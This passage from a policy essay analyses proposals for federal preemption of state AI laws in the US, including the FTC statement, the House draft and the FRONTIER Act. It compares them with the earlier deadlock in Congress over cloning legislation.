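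Both tools have limits. The task force has to persuade judges, and so far it has helped pause one Colorado law, which legislators then replaced. The threat to funding matters only to a state that wants the money more than the law, and a state could sue, arguing that Congress never attached this condition to the program. States did not appear deterred. Six months after Trump's order, they were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

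In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that federal law already preempts some state AI laws. The FTC described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. This conflict preemption argument is weak because the FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which does not obviously conflict with a state rule against discrimination. A policy statement also does not bind judges. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and by then Colorado had already replaced its law.

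On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first detailed alternative, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

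A document from Trahan's office listed the state laws the draft would preempt, including AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI had failed to get a judge to block. The document described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, because state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself made no such distinction. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

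Obernolte and Trahan's formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" refers only to obligations that states add later, the three frontier laws would survive, as older cloning laws would have under Greenwood's bill, but they would not survive if it refers to anything beyond the federal requirements.

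On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan called for "floor preemption," in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The table compares these designs with Greenwood's.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwood's cloning bill, 2003 | Later laws that differed from the federal rules or banned SCNT research | Laws already in force |
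| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | General laws that also apply to AI |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers in three areas | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, state purchasing |
| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | More protective laws |

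Each successive bill would have displaced fewer state laws, but proposals for federal regulation have become more ambitious. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would go well beyond those of California, New York and Illinois, which rely on disclosure and incident reports, along with audits in Illinois. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning it would serve the companies it regulated.

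Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect state laws to keep differing but think the election could lead to a federal standard. Pending bills expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case for one federal rule

Supporters of a single national rule point out that companies sell the same AI models across the country. A developer can change some features by location, such as a chatbot's settings for children. But it cannot sensibly train one frontier model for California and another for Texas, so a state rule about training affects every customer. This alone doesn't show that Congress should override the states. Farmers also sell pork nationally, and they now meet California's standard for the pork they sell there.

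The next premise is that differing rules are costly. It applies little to the frontier laws so far, because California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds. Where the three laws differ, as on the deadline for reporting an incident, a company can satisfy all of them by following the strictest. If each extra state cost a developer $1 million a year, fifty states would cost $50 million, which is 10% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold but 0.5% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Contradictory rules would be a more serious problem, for example if one state required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

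State laws differ more on hiring, lending and chatbots, and those laws often affect smaller businesses that can less easily afford lawyers. Yet the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would largely leave those laws alone and concentrate on developers, where the main state laws are already similar. The cost of complying with different state laws is therefore a reason to pass a different bill from the ones Obernolte and Trahan wrote, unless the frontier laws are likely to diverge soon.

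Supporters of preemption also object that one state can govern people who have no vote there. About one American in nine lives in California, but a developer that changes its model to comply with California law changes it for everyone. This is a fair democratic objection, and it applies most clearly to a state law that restricts training itself. It applies less to a requirement to publish a safety framework, which places almost no burden on people in other states and may benefit them. A federal ceiling would create the reverse problem, because members of Congress from the other 49 states could remove protections that California's legislature had approved for its own residents.

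The final premise is that Congress can write an adequate standard. This matters most because states can't correct a bad one under a federal ceiling. The June draft offers some support, because it shows that a federal ceiling need not be weaker than the state laws it replaces. A developer that broke the draft's rules for 30 days could have owed $30 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The draft also would have required audits twice a year, while Illinois will require them annually.

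Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." He thought the draft fell short, particularly on child safety and consumer protection. As written, the draft preempted only laws on developing models, but his criticism is fair if judges would read "development" broadly. Adam's Law, for instance, requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new chatbot, and a company could argue that this regulates development. The FRONTIER Act avoids that dispute by expressly exempting protections for minors from preemption.

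A standard that is adequate in 2027 may also be out of date by 2029. Congress spent six years on cloning, while the method hardly changed, and enacted nothing. A ceiling that expires after three years limits the damage from a mistake, but developers could release several generations of models before states regained their power to act.

### The case for state action

Defenders of state laws point out that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" over the past two decades. He objected that the June draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling." The historical claim is sound, but it doesn't show that the states' laws were good ones. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that its own governor immediately wanted to change.

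States can also try different rules and learn from one another. This was useful with stem cells, because researchers could compare states that funded the work with states that did not. It will be harder to learn from state AI laws. If a developer uses the same safety practices everywhere, states with and without a frontier law get much the same model, so nobody can compare outcomes with and without the law. California, New York and Illinois have also borrowed so heavily from one another that their laws do not test three separate approaches. States would learn more from one another's rules on local uses, such as AI in hiring.

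Another defense is that people with different values should be able to live under different laws. Korobkin made this argument about cloning, where it suited a dispute over the moral standing of an embryo. It also suits questions such as how much time a child should spend with a chatbot, but it is much weaker for catastrophic risk. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, an infection could spread from a state with no AI law to a state with a strict one. That risk is a reason for a national minimum, but it does not justify a ceiling, which would prevent states from adopting stricter rules.

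State laws may also make a good federal law more likely. Companies that want uniform rules have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange, but they lose that reason if Congress preempts the states first. The record so far fits this account. The 2025 moratorium included no federal safeguards and lost 99 to 1, while the 2026 draft, which came after more states had acted, included audits and heavy penalties. But legislators had other reasons to add safeguards, including growing public worry about AI, so the state laws may explain only part of the change.

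### Why AI companies want an override more than scientists did

Stem cell scientists could escape a state's laws by moving, without help from Congress. Universities in permissive states gained from restrictions elsewhere because they could recruit the scientists who left.

An AI company would have to stop selling in a state to escape its laws, and leaving California would mean giving up a market with about a ninth of the country's people. Preemption therefore matters much more to the AI industry than it did to biologists, and the industry has super PACs to help it argue for it.

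The strongest supporters of a federal cloning law were opponents of the research. They thought destroying a cloned embryo was wrong wherever it happened, so state bans could not satisfy them while California allowed it, and they wanted Congress to extend a restriction to the whole country. Many AI companies instead want Congress to limit restrictions. The closer precedent for their goal is Greenwood's bill, which failed twice in the House.

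The stronger demand for preemption makes a serious attempt more likely for AI than it was for stem cells. It does not raise the chance of success as much, because preemption with a wider reach also gives more people a reason to oppose it. State officials of both parties, parents' groups and safety organizations would lose something under a broad federal limit on state AI rules. Few people outside medicine and the anti-abortion movement followed the cloning bills closely.

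### Whether Congress could deadlock again

The cloning bills failed because each camp's leaders preferred the status quo to the other side's proposal. The table compares their preferences with those suggested by the main positions on AI preemption.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of research cloning | Ban on all cloning | No federal law | Reproductive ban only |
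| Supporters of research cloning | Reproductive ban only | No federal law | Ban on all cloning |
| Supporters of light AI regulation | Light federal rules with a ceiling | No federal law | Strict federal rules with a floor |
| Supporters of strict AI regulation | Strict federal rules with a floor | No federal law | Light federal rules with a ceiling |

If those were the only choices, Congress would probably pass nothing. Trump can veto a strict floor until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats can refuse to bring a light ceiling to a vote. Even a bill with a majority in both chambers will usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

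But AI allows more compromises than cloning did. A cloning law either allowed scientists to create embryos for research or did not, and a short moratorium only postponed the decision. Negotiators on AI can combine strict federal rules with a ban on stricter state ones, limit that ban to a few subjects, and let it expire. A company might prefer one strict set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules, and a safety group might give up some state powers in return for a federal authority to block dangerous training. Amodei's proposals are a plausible starting point for such a bargain, although Sacks's reaction suggests the White House would resist it.

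Trahan's floor would be harder to trade. It would add federal rules without relieving companies of stricter state laws, so companies that want uniformity would gain very little from it. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Adam's Law, for example, has higher penalties than the merged initiative on children and chatbots would have had, but it requires audits half as often. If Congress had enacted the initiative's terms as a floor, a company could have sued over whether California's law was stricter as a whole or only in parts.

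Delay also hurts the two sides more unequally than it did with cloning. Each new state law makes it more expensive for AI companies to go without a federal one, so they may accept stricter terms in 2028 than in 2027. That pressure will stay weak if other states closely copy the existing frontier laws, because companies would then have most of the uniformity they want without an act of Congress.
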